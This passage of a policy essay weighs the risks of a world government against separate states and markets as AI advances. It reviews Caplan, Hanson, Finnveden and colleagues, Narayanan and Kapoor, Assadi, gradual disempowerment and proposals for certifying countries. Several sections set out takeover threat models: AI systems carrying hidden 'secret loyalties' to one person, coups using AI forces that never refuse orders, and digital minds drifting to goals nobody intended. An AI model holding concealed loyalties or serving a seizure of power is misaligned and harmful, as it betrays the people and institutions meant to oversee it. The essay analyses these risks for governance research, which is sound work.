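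There is some evidence against the last point. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), cited a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people stopped ageing, presumably because most dictators fall for other reasons first. Caplan also had very few cases, and he counted the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one. Even in a world state with no foreign countries for comparison, people could still remember or read about a time when they were freer.

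Caplan thought that a world government would begin democratically or not at all, but would then have at least a modest chance of decaying into tyranny. Somin gave the example of a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Its risk over a century is about 63 per cent. Somin mistakenly put it at 37 per cent, which is the chance that it stays democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1 per cent a year, the risk over a century would be about 10 per cent. Nobody knows the right yearly figure, but Somin thought it could be well above 1 per cent because most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy.

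Bostrom suggested in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present order does, because a country that made a breakthrough in AI could otherwise subjugate the rest. Caplan answered in 2008 that modern communications would keep any country from monopolising a breakthrough long enough to do this. The debate about a single leading AI project is largely about whether he was right. If he was wrong, the country with the breakthrough may impose an undemocratic world government on people who rejected a democratic one.

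The political theorist Daniel Deudney gives the fullest constitutional reply. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argued that security now requires a world government whose parts restrain one another, and that political liberty cannot survive without new kinds of global union. He called this kind of order "negarchy" and placed it between anarchy and hierarchy. According to a review for the Carnegie Council, order in a negarchy comes mainly from mutual restraint. Deudney's historical example, in his article *The Philadelphian system* (online 2009), was the American Union from 1787 to 1861, which he saw as an answer to both war between states and despotism at home.

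The example also shows how a union can restrain its members and still fail the people in them. By 1860 about four million people in the United States were enslaved, and the Union broke down in a civil war the following year. A critical review of the book, *The Long View*, objected that such institutions work only if honest and public-spirited people run them. Somin supports this objection with evidence that in the United States, Canada and Australia the central government has tended to gain power over time, and constitutional limits have often given way in a crisis.

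Deudney's reply needs a further condition once AI can replace soldiers. The members of a union can restrain one another only if each holds some force that the others cannot switch off. Human armies provide a little of this protection without anyone planning it, because soldiers may refuse to attack their own towns. With AI forces, whoever controls the software might control every unit at once. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists "secret loyalties" among the ways someone could use AI to seize power. These are hidden objectives that make a system serve one person or group, and the post suggests audits to find them. Mutual restraint could therefore survive if each member kept its own systems on its own territory and could check them itself, but probably not if one supplier built them all, however carefully the constitution divided the offices.

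### Stagnation under a competent government

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson worried about a world government that governs well. He wrote that existing forms of government can't manage a whole world, so a world government built on them probably wouldn't last. "Futarchy", a form of government he invented, might be able to. Under futarchy, people decide which outcomes they want and how to measure them, and betting markets choose policies by predicting which ones would score best. If a world futarchy aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, even as the culture drifted in directions that let humanity shrink comfortably towards extinction.

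The residents of that world are content and may keep most of their liberties, so it need not be oppressive in the strict sense. But they lack a competitor whose success could show them that they had gone wrong. In a related post, *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggested that weak governments in the past left room for competition between societies, which kept their cultures well adapted. He thought stronger governments would make some places far better adapted and others far worse, and that this variety would be useful in the long run despite a painful transition. That benefit depends on having many separately governed places, whereas a single world government would allow only one attempt.

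A world government could keep some variety on purpose by letting regions try different policies and copying the ones that work. But these experiments would continue only as long as the central government allowed them, and a government bent on self-preservation would stop any that threatened it. People could also give it a better goal, and Hanson hoped that a futarchy with a long-term goal might prevent civilisation from collapsing. AI might make a world government as competent as Hanson feared even if nobody adopts futarchy. Still, his argument depends on a form of government that no country has tried, so it deserves less weight than Caplan's, which has at least some historical support.

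### Rules that AI could keep in force

Finnveden and colleagues asked how long an institution could last if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They concluded that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, provided that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They mainly addressed whether this would be feasible, and said much less about whether anyone would choose to do it.

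Such an institution would first need to preserve its goals exactly. An AI system could learn the founders' aims in great detail, and later officials could start up a fresh copy and ask it questions that the founders never considered, which a written constitution cannot answer. Digital error correction would protect the stored copies. If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given digit, a majority vote fails only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the vote fails about 0.001 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

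The institution would also need its AI systems to stay loyal. The systems would have to learn about the world to act in it, and learning might change their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise the others, and use simulated crises to test whether they would betray it. If some idea reliably changed the systems' judgement, the institution could keep them away from it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technological progress. The three researchers were less sure about keeping the systems loyal than about the storage. The scheme also requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. The researchers thought a simplified version was probably solvable with enough time, but nobody had solved it when they wrote.

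Finally, the institution would have to survive its opponents. Governments have fallen to foreign armies, changed when their leaders died, adapted to new technologies and lost power in coups. A world institution would have no foreign enemies, and its AI systems would not grow old. A coup usually needs part of the army to join in or stand aside, and AI soldiers loyal to the institution would do neither. Replacing people with AI matters most here, because it removes a limit that even the kind of totalitarian world state Caplan describes would have faced.

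AI could also watch everyone, at a price that may become affordable. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that rate, a separate AI watcher for each person would cost about $88,000 a year, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, which is several times the world's annual output. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, so a hundredfold fall, to $7 trillion a year, would take between about 8 and 26 years. Finnveden and colleagues thought much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

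The same methods could also protect freedom. An institution could enforce basic rights and resist every change except those made by democratic vote. AI soldiers could have instructions to refuse unlawful orders, and they might do so more reliably than people, who can be frightened or bribed. This is the best reply to the worry about losing human refusal, but it depends heavily on the founders and on anyone who can later edit the instructions. Human soldiers have sometimes refused orders that no lawmaker foresaw. There may also be no obvious moment to object, since Finnveden and colleagues expected that an institution could first secure itself for a few decades and then extend that to centuries.

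### An authority over AI alone

Another reply is to limit the authority to one technology. People could still move between countries with different laws on everything else, and national governments would keep their own police and courts. Caplan and Somin doubted that such limits would last. Caplan argued, for example, that a world environmental agency with enough power to meet its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect so much of the economy. Somin added that a body that never called itself a government might be more dangerous than one that did, because voters would be slower to notice what it had become.

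For AI, the one-technology reply is fairly strong if the authority only enforces limits and weak if it also runs the leading project. An authority that caps the amount of compute anyone may use and inspects data centres has no AI army. If the cap works, nobody else has one either, so rulers everywhere still need human soldiers. An authority that builds and operates the most capable systems on the world's behalf would have the means to replace those soldiers, whatever its founding treaty said about its remit. Even an authority that only enforces limits could become intrusive if a long halt eventually required it to watch ordinary computers, although that would still fall well short of Bostrom's panopticon.

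### The cost of too little authority

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, the sociologist James Hughes (2008) told an audience concerned with catastrophic risk that people who worry about world tyranny see only half of the problem, because there are "also risks of anarchy". He claimed that living without a government in Somalia harmed the average person more than Stalin's worst excesses had harmed the average Soviet citizen. The comparison is unconvincing. Caplan put the number of civilians killed by the Soviet state at about 20 million, and a world without a world government is unlike Somalia because most people have a national government.

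Hughes was more convincing about particular failures of cooperation. Other countries had not stopped the killing in Darfur, and the World Health Organization could tell governments to report an outbreak within 24 hours but could not make them do it. Compared with these failures, he thought, the danger from a world government was "hypothetical totalitarianism". That was a fair description of the near future in 2008. AI makes it less fair because it could provide the tools of lasting control, but it may also create more dangers that separate states fail to prevent. Hughes also estimated that between a quarter and a half of the world's people lived under authoritarian governments, which helps his opponents, because a truly representative world body would have to give those governments seats. He hoped that they would become democratic in time.

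### Comparing the two dangers

Caplan feared that exaggerated worries about doom would lead people to accept a world government, and the investor Peter Thiel has since made a similar claim. But Caplan agreed that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. The important question is therefore how much protection a world state would have to provide to be worth the risk.

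Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He described all three figures as guesswork.

On these figures, moving from the present number of countries to a single one adds 24.9 percentage points to the chance of lasting totalitarianism. If that outcome and a global catastrophe would be equally bad, a world state would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by 24.9 points over the same period to break even. If lasting oppression is half as bad as the catastrophe, the required cut is about 12.5 points. In general, the required cut is the added chance of oppression multiplied by how bad oppression is relative to catastrophe. The table shows how the result changes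 with other inputs, all invented except Caplan's two probabilities.

| Chance of lasting totalitarianism with one state | Chance with separate states | Oppression compared with catastrophe | Cut in catastrophe needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | Equally bad | 24.9 points |
| 25% | 0.1% | Half as bad | 12.5 points |
| 25% | 0.1% | Twice as bad | 49.8 points |
| 5% | 0.1% | Equally bad | 4.9 points |
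| 25% | 10% | Equally bad | 15 points |

Caplan wondered whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. A reader who thinks it would be has reason to favour the third row. A reader who thinks people could eventually recover from almost any tyranny, but not from extinction, would lean towards the second. The fourth might suit a reader who trusts Deudney's restraints to hold.

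Whether a world state is worth the risk also depends on how likely a catastrophe is without one, because it cannot remove more risk than exists. If it could halve the chance of catastrophe, that chance would have to start at about 50 per cent for the world state to break even in the first row. On Caplan's figures, someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent should reject the world state even if it removed the danger completely, unless they think lasting oppression would be at most about 40 per cent as bad as the catastrophe.

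A temporary authority might be much easier to justify. If Caplan's 25 per cent risk built up evenly over ten centuries, the risk per century would be about 3 per cent. An authority that ended after a hundred years would then need to reduce the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points. However, a government that is becoming tyrannical is the least likely to give up power on schedule.

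AI could change both of Caplan's probabilities, since he wrote mainly about brain research, genetics and longer lives. If Finnveden and colleagues are right, 25 per cent may be too low for a world state with AI soldiers and officials. The 0.1 per cent may also be too low, because it depends on free countries surviving alongside unfree ones, and a country with a large enough lead in AI might conquer its neighbours. If both probabilities rise by the same amount, the required cut stays the same.

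The two dangers are also connected, though the calculation treats them as separate. Caplan observed that totalitarian governments are bad at foreseeing disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world state that became totalitarian might therefore lose much of the protection that had justified creating it. And the calculation leaves out oppression by separate states. By Caplan's count, the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, each ruling one country among many, killed more than 100 million civilians.

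## Theoretical arguments that states and markets would go on governing

The current system of states and markets has an advantage over a central authority because nobody has to agree to it. It would continue if AI changed the world slowly enough for present institutions to cope, or if the United States and China both refused to accept a higher authority. But a world of separate governments can also go badly, and several writers have described how it might lose most of its liberty without a world government.

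### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that existing institutions can cope with advanced AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades and stayed under human control. They offered this as the median outcome and declined to give probabilities.

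"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of new AI methods from the building of products and from the decision of people and organisations to use them. Invention can be fast while the later stages are slow. In earlier work, they had listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as to set insurance premiums or judge criminal risk, and most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Complex models fail in ways that testers miss. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on the doctor's diagnosis.

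People are slow to change how they work, even where little can go wrong. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to measurably raise productivity, because factory owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines.

If this is right, a central authority is much less urgent. Governments would have decades to write rules. A company or country with the best laboratory would also find it hard to turn its lead into control of a whole economy, and it would need that control to become a world government.

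Narayanan and Kapoor also opposed non-proliferation, policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on releasing them for anyone to download. The know-how is already widespread. Like those who think a lasting halt would need a world police state, they expected enforcement to become more draconian as training got cheaper. They concluded that governments should mostly stop trying to restrict the technology and should instead build resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. For example, firms that make genetic material can screen their orders better, and hospitals can use AI to find security flaws in their software before attackers do. They also wanted several regulators, ideally in competition, instead of a single regulator for everything.

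Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that restricting AI to a few companies concentrates power. Those companies would face less competition, and only their staff would have the access needed for serious safety research. If most applications ran on the same few models, a flaw in one model would expose them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that ran Microsoft Windows. So a policy meant to prevent catastrophe could produce some of the centralised power that people fear from a world authority. This is a good argument against licences that only the largest companies can obtain. It is weaker against a cap on everyone's compute, which gives nobody a monopoly on the most advanced systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged a trade-off, since open models and competition might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

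Critics dispute the forecast itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will make current estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but says it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

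The evidence from 2026 supports slow change in the economy but gives no reason to expect dangerous capabilities to spread slowly. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cited the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. It also put the gap between the most advanced systems and those available to the public at a few months at most. In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman had expected free copies of leading models to appear after two or three years. Neither figure is a careful measurement, but a fall from years to months matters because, as Narayanan and Kapoor conceded, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. Unemployment figures are a poor guide to that danger,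 and they would also look much the same in the years just before a self-improvement loop began.

Resilience also requires governments to do a lot. Congress would have to pass laws and find money, agencies would have to work together, and somebody would have to help schools, power grids and small hospitals defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the American government was bad at this work and noted that it had taken no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency requirements. They warned that governments that neglect resilience may later feel forced to adopt harsher and less effective measures. They are thus partly predicting that current arrangements will continue and partly hoping that ordinary policymaking will improve.

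### Rivals without a superior

Even if AI develops fast, the two leading countries may refuse to accept an authority above them. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that China and the United States both treat AI as a contest that only one side can win, and that each fears the other's lead more than any risk the technology poses to society. Both governments see a pause as unilateral disarmament. A central authority would require more than a pause, since both would have to admit inspectors and obey a body that the other might come to dominate. The remaining countries could set up an authority without them, but it would govern very little of the most advanced AI.

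In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI drew on a standard theory of why even sensible leaders fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Suppose two countries agree that the first would win a war 60 per cent of the time. They could split the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid the damage of fighting. But the first country would then be stronger and might demand more, and no court could hold it to the bargain. A country also often cannot prove how strong it is without revealing something that weakens it. Both difficulties apply to AI. A government that held back on AI could not be sure its rival would do the same next year, and it could not show what its own systems can do without helping the rival to copy them.

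A world authority could enforce such bargains, which is much of its appeal. But the two countries would have to trust each other considerably to create one, and if they did, they would need the authority less.

The argument from rivalry holds only while the rivals are roughly equal, because one with a decisive lead would not need the other's consent. Extreme danger might also weaken the argument. Bremmer and Suleyman thought that self-replicating systems outside anyone's control would give both governments strong reasons to cooperate on containment, and that both already had an interest in keeping powerful systems away from criminals. But the two governments could cooperate through a treaty between equals, which would probably extend current arrangements more than replace them.

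### Firms as partners in government

Bremmer and Suleyman added that states no longer govern alone. They called the emerging order "technopolar", because technology companies have powers in their own domains that once belonged only to states. They expected AI to weaken Western governments relative to these companies, while China has drawn its companies into the state. They therefore wanted companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, although governments would keep a final veto. If they are right, an authority created by states alone would leave out many of the people who decide what AI systems do.

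Suleyman ran an AI company at the time, so he had an interest in companies having a say in governance. A more serious objection, which Forethought also raised, is that a company's power lasts only as long as its home government tolerates it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a worrying example of state control, the American government's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Bremmer and Suleyman's account is more convincing about who understands the technology and makes daily decisions than about who would win a confrontation between a company and a government.

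### The tools of continuation

If current arrangements continued, developers would face a patchwork of limits, the most familiar of which is national regulation. A regulator can keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. Regulators can also add rules after a failure. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, to which automated trading probably contributed, they introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

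Narayanan and Kapoor argued against the idea that countries would compete to have the weakest AI rules. Accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them, they wrote, so each government has its own reason to prevent them. They compared AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons and provoked a strong public backlash in many countries. Their argument works for a faulty medical device but not for a model that helps somebody make a weapon, because lax rules in one country can then endanger people everywhere else.

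Liability law makes developers pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to be careful beforehand. Insurance makes that reason more immediate, since an insurer can charge a careless company more each year or refuse to cover it. Both tools work best when harms are common, easy to trace and smaller than the company's assets. Courts can usually tell whether a car's brakes failed, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done. A catastrophe could also cause damage worth many times the developer's assets, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter the worst outcomes. And a victim who wins in one country may be unable to collect if the company owns nothing there and courts in its home country won't enforce the judgment.

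Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a hybrid they call regulatory markets. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It licenses private regulators to work out detailed rules and requires each developer to buy supervision from one of them. The regulators compete, so they have a reason to find cheaper ways to reach the required result. Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator, so the government has to check results and withdraw licences from regulators that fall short. It can check results for car accidents, but it cannot compare regulators by their record on a disaster that has never happened. If several countries recognised one another's licences, developers might also move to whichever country licensed the most lenient regulators.

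Unlike these tools, export controls let a government act against developers in other countries. It can slow the training of large models abroad by withholding advanced chips. But as Bremmer and Suleyman pointed out, running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the controls do little once a copy has crossed the border. Controls on the software itself have a poor record. Narayanan and Kapoor recalled that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

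Finally, countries can recognise one another's standards, so that a product that passes one country's tests can be sold in all of them. Developers then have a strong commercial reason to meet the standard, and no country has to answer to a higher authority. This depends on countries trusting each other's testers. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States, whose regulator had certified it. The United States and China would probably trust each other's tests of advanced AI far less than aviation regulators trusted one another before those crashes.

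Most of these tools work because a developer wants something that a government can withhold, such as access to customers, insurance, a licence or chips. A military laboratory that sells nothing and builds its own chips wants none of these from a foreign government. Extending current arrangements would therefore leave the largest gap where rivalry between states is most intense.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

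Competition between separate states and firms can push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi called the result an "evolutionary future", and his main example is the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from a given area than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced, but a band that refused to farm was likely to lose its territory.

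AI could start a similar process. Assadi imagined digital minds that do most of the world's work and that people can easily copy and modify. Those most devoted to their work would multiply, and others would disappear. After enough rounds of this, the surviving minds might have goals nobody intended and might already be making the important decisions.

He thought three things might prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that win in competition but make life worse. States could agree to ban them if they coordinated well enough. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. If nothing else could prevent it, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing.

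For example, someone might give a 90 per cent chance that there will be no world government, a 60 per cent chance that coordination will then fail, and a 70 per cent chance that defence will not have a strong advantage either. The lower limit is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38 per cent. Assadi would reduce this to allow for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. To bring the limit down to 5 per cent while keeping the 90 per cent figure, they would have to cut each of the other two to about 24 per cent. So anyone who believes that humanity will choose its future, and is confident that continuation will last, also needs to be fairly confident that coordination will succeed or that defence will have a strong advantage.

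One objection is that modern countries often ignore competitive pressure and survive. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Assadi replied that this freedom may be temporary. Rich societies can afford inefficient choices, but growth in income per person may eventually stop. Rapid technological change also lets inefficient practices survive for now, because conditions change before the most competitive practices can spread everywhere.

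Cooperation without a government is a better answer. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best spots. They watched one another and needed no outside enforcer. Countries have also cooperated successfully to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But cooperation on AI would depend heavily on verification, because it is much harder to see what a rival's engineers are doing inside a data centre than to see a boat in the wrong place.

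Assadi left open how good or bad an unchosen future would be. He warned that trying to prevent it with a world government would raise the risk of global tyranny.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Competition might also weaken the ties between governments and their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so cannot neglect them too badly. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so the American economy consists largely of people making things for one another.

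If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, firms that keep their staff lose out to firms that replace them. Wages then stop being people's main source of income. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies, so they lose less by neglecting schools or cutting back civil liberties. Rival states press one another to automate their armies and ministries. Change in one area makes change in the others harder to resist, because companies enriched by AI can pay for lobbying and advertising to keep the rules in their favour. This can all happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the laws.

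Kulveit and colleagues compared such governments to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens. Rulers of these states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no taxes have less reason to take part in politics. By contrast, South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers and became democracies within about two generations.

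The comparison has exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it discovered its large oil fields and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive even when a state no longer depends on taxing ordinary wages. But advanced AI might replace soldiers, judges and civil servants, which oil did not do in Norway.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected more broadly that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show people sliding towards disaster without organising against it. But people act on what they expect. If depositors expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers and voters who expect AI to displace them may form movements and demand new laws long before it could do so. He coined the term "social singularity" for an abrupt break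 in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than its arrival.

This is a strong objection to the idea that people would give up their influence without resisting. It offers less reassurance that they would succeed, and Jedlička himself expected that major social conflict might accompany the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues thought that governments with good enough AI could predict unrest and shut it down early. Resistance would therefore work best while the state still needs people, so the speed of adoption matters again. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will keep moving into tasks that machines do not yet do, that period could last a very long time.

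### Seizures of national power

A few people could also take over a state on purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, considered AI systems that would be better than the best human experts at planning, weapons development and cyberattack. They thought the most likely plotters were heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

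Davidson and colleagues started from the premise that dictators need other people's help. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues feared that a leader could avoid such refusals by staffing the army and the civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. They also feared that a developer could hide such loyalties in systems that other people buy and trust, or that a small circle could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and arm a takeover.

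Armies buy new equipment slowly and test it for years, so a leader could not quickly replace his soldiers with AI, and other officials would have time to notice and object. Davidson and colleagues suggested that governments use that time to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers and set rules for their own use of AI. They also suggested that AI projects let outsiders audit their systems and share access to the most capable ones. These safeguards seem sensible, and most are compatible with current arrangements. They are weakest against a head of state who controls procurement and appoints the auditors. An army could also skip its usual tests because it was at war or feared losing one.

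### Too much state and too little

Fear of a state that is too powerful can lead people to make government too weak. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier examined both failures in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They built on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a despotic state, where people fear the government, and an absent one, where they fear one another because no government can keep order. AI could push a country out on either side. It could give officials the means to watch and control everyone, or it could give companies, gangs and other private groups so much power that the state could no longer govern them.

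*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) describes China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as leaving the corridor for despotism, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as having a persistently weak state. Britain stayed inside because its state and society grew stronger together. The scores behind these paths come from a language model and should be treated with caution. For example, the account of the Congo places Mobutu's rule before independence in 1960, although he seized power in 1965.

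*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies the same idea to AI policy. It treats courts that protect rights, independent regulators and competitive markets as what keeps a democracy inside the corridor. AI could help on both sides, for example if citizens and journalists used it to check what officials do. But a remedy for one failure can cause the other. A government that takes control of AI companies to stop private groups from becoming too strong also gains better surveillance tools.

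The corridor's main weakness as a guide is that it treats state power as a single quantity. A government may be strong enough to watch its citizens but too weak to restrain the company that supplies the cameras. Such a country would suffer from both failures, and advice to strengthen or weaken the state would not help it much. Bremmer and Suleyman's account of companies that rival governments makes this combination quite plausible.

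### What separate states are worth

All of these dangers can arise in one country after another without a world government. A national tyranny run by AI could be as bad for the people living under it as a global one. The main difference is that there may still be other countries to flee to, and freer neighbours, whose example Caplan says helped to soften totalitarian rule.

The difference would disappear if every country that might take in refugees became oppressive too. If there were ten such countries, each with an even chance of becoming oppressive, and their outcomes were independent, the chance of all ten becoming oppressive would be about 1 in 1,000. But the causes that Kulveit and colleagues describe would affect every country at once, since all of them would face the same pressure to automate. The countries might also buy their AI from the same two or three companies, so one hidden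 loyalty in that AI could corrupt several governments together. A common cause of this kind could bring the chance of all ten becoming oppressive close to 50 per cent.

Free countries could also survive without helping people elsewhere. They might refuse to admit refugees whose labour they no longer need, or a regime with very good surveillance might stop anyone from leaving. Pressure from abroad could also fail, because a country that fell behind its neighbours used to risk defeat, but if defence becomes much easier than attack, a tyranny could stagnate without that risk. Assadi hoped that a strong defensive advantage might let communities choose their own way of life, but it would also protect their rulers.

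## What the proposed institutions would have the power to do

Oppression could come from separate states as well as from a world authority, so the risk depends largely on the powers each institution would have. Published proposals for governing AI range from a committee that grades countries' laws to a treaty that lets its members bomb data centres.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023), an early survey of the options, described a commission of experts to report on the risks and benefits of AI, a governance organisation to set safety standards and perhaps check whether countries met them, a programme to spread access to advanced systems, and a joint research project on safety. Only the governance organisation would have had much power over states. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that by March 2024 the search for a single global institution had faded, because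 AI raised too many different problems and relations between governments were too complicated. Many people instead expected several overlapping bodies, which would extend current arrangements.

### Certifying countries

The least intrusive of the detailed proposals comes from Trager (2026), who studies international governance at Oxford and helped write the 2023 survey. In a December article for *Foreign Affairs*, he called for an organisation that would set AI safety standards and certify the countries whose laws meet them. It would not send inspectors into companies.

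His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration rather than a treaty. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, and it puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Banks elsewhere must take extra care with customers from a black-listed country. A mistake can cost a bank billions of dollars in fines, so many banks stop doing business there. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

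An AI organisation could work much the same way. Its standards might require governments to ban models that pose serious biological risks, make companies accept outside safety tests, and let AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision. Anyone could read a country's laws to check whether it had adopted these rules. The organisation would check whether companies obeyed them by collecting data from firms that supply computing power and from developers that agreed to share information. Members could refuse to buy AI products from countries that failed to meet the standards, or to sell those countries chips, cloud services and chipmaking machines. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) had proposed a similar plan in which members would also refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries.

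The threat to stop trading works best against countries that need the trade more than their partners do. In 2016 the FATF found that the United States did not comply with its standard on revealing who really owns companies, but it never put the United States on either list. An AI organisation would probably find it just as hard to blacklist the United States or China. Trager thought that both were likely to join, especially if their trading partners did. Those partners have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and South Korea makes the memory. But both countries rely on American military protection, so they would hesitate to use that leverage against the United States.

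The organisation would also learn little about what happens inside a laboratory from reading a country's laws. A company that rents computing power leaves records with its supplier, but one that owns its data centres can keep the records to itself, and a military laboratory would probably share nothing. The 2023 plan left out military AI. An organisation this limited could hardly become oppressive, since it would have no police or AI systems of its own, and a member could stop applying its standards at any time if it was willing to lose some trade.

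Such an organisation would depend heavily on national regulators. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, the heads of the three leading American AI companies published proposals for regulating AI in the United States in June and July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold, legal power to block releases, and fines based on revenue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body funded by the industry, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. If the certifying organisation accepted industry-funded regulators, the AI companies would be paying for their own supervision.

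### Shares in AI companies and joint projects

Control could also spread through ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that one or more companies develop AGI while people worldwide buy shares in them. The companies would strengthen their internal governance, and the government of the country where they operate would set rules for responsible development. The model also calls for reducing the risk that a government takes the companies from their owners. Countries could add any international agreements they found desirable and feasible. Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo", or more precisely something that the status quo imperfectly resembles.

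Open global investment would create no new power to compel anyone. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that both individuals and foreign governments could invest in the companies, which would most likely be American. Bostrom considered the model robust because it relies on existing property norms, which have a long record in practice, whereas a newly designed agency would be untested. He also thought it more practical than a joint government project if AGI is only a few years away.

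Wider share ownership spreads wealth more reliably than control. Technology companies commonly give founders' shares ten votes each and other shares one. If the founders own 15 per cent of such a company and foreign investors own 40 per cent, the founders have about 64 per cent of the votes and the foreign investors about 17 per cent. Even a foreign majority would depend on the host country's courts to enforce its rights, and the host government could overrule the shareholders in an emergency. People with no savings would have no vote unless their governments invested for them.

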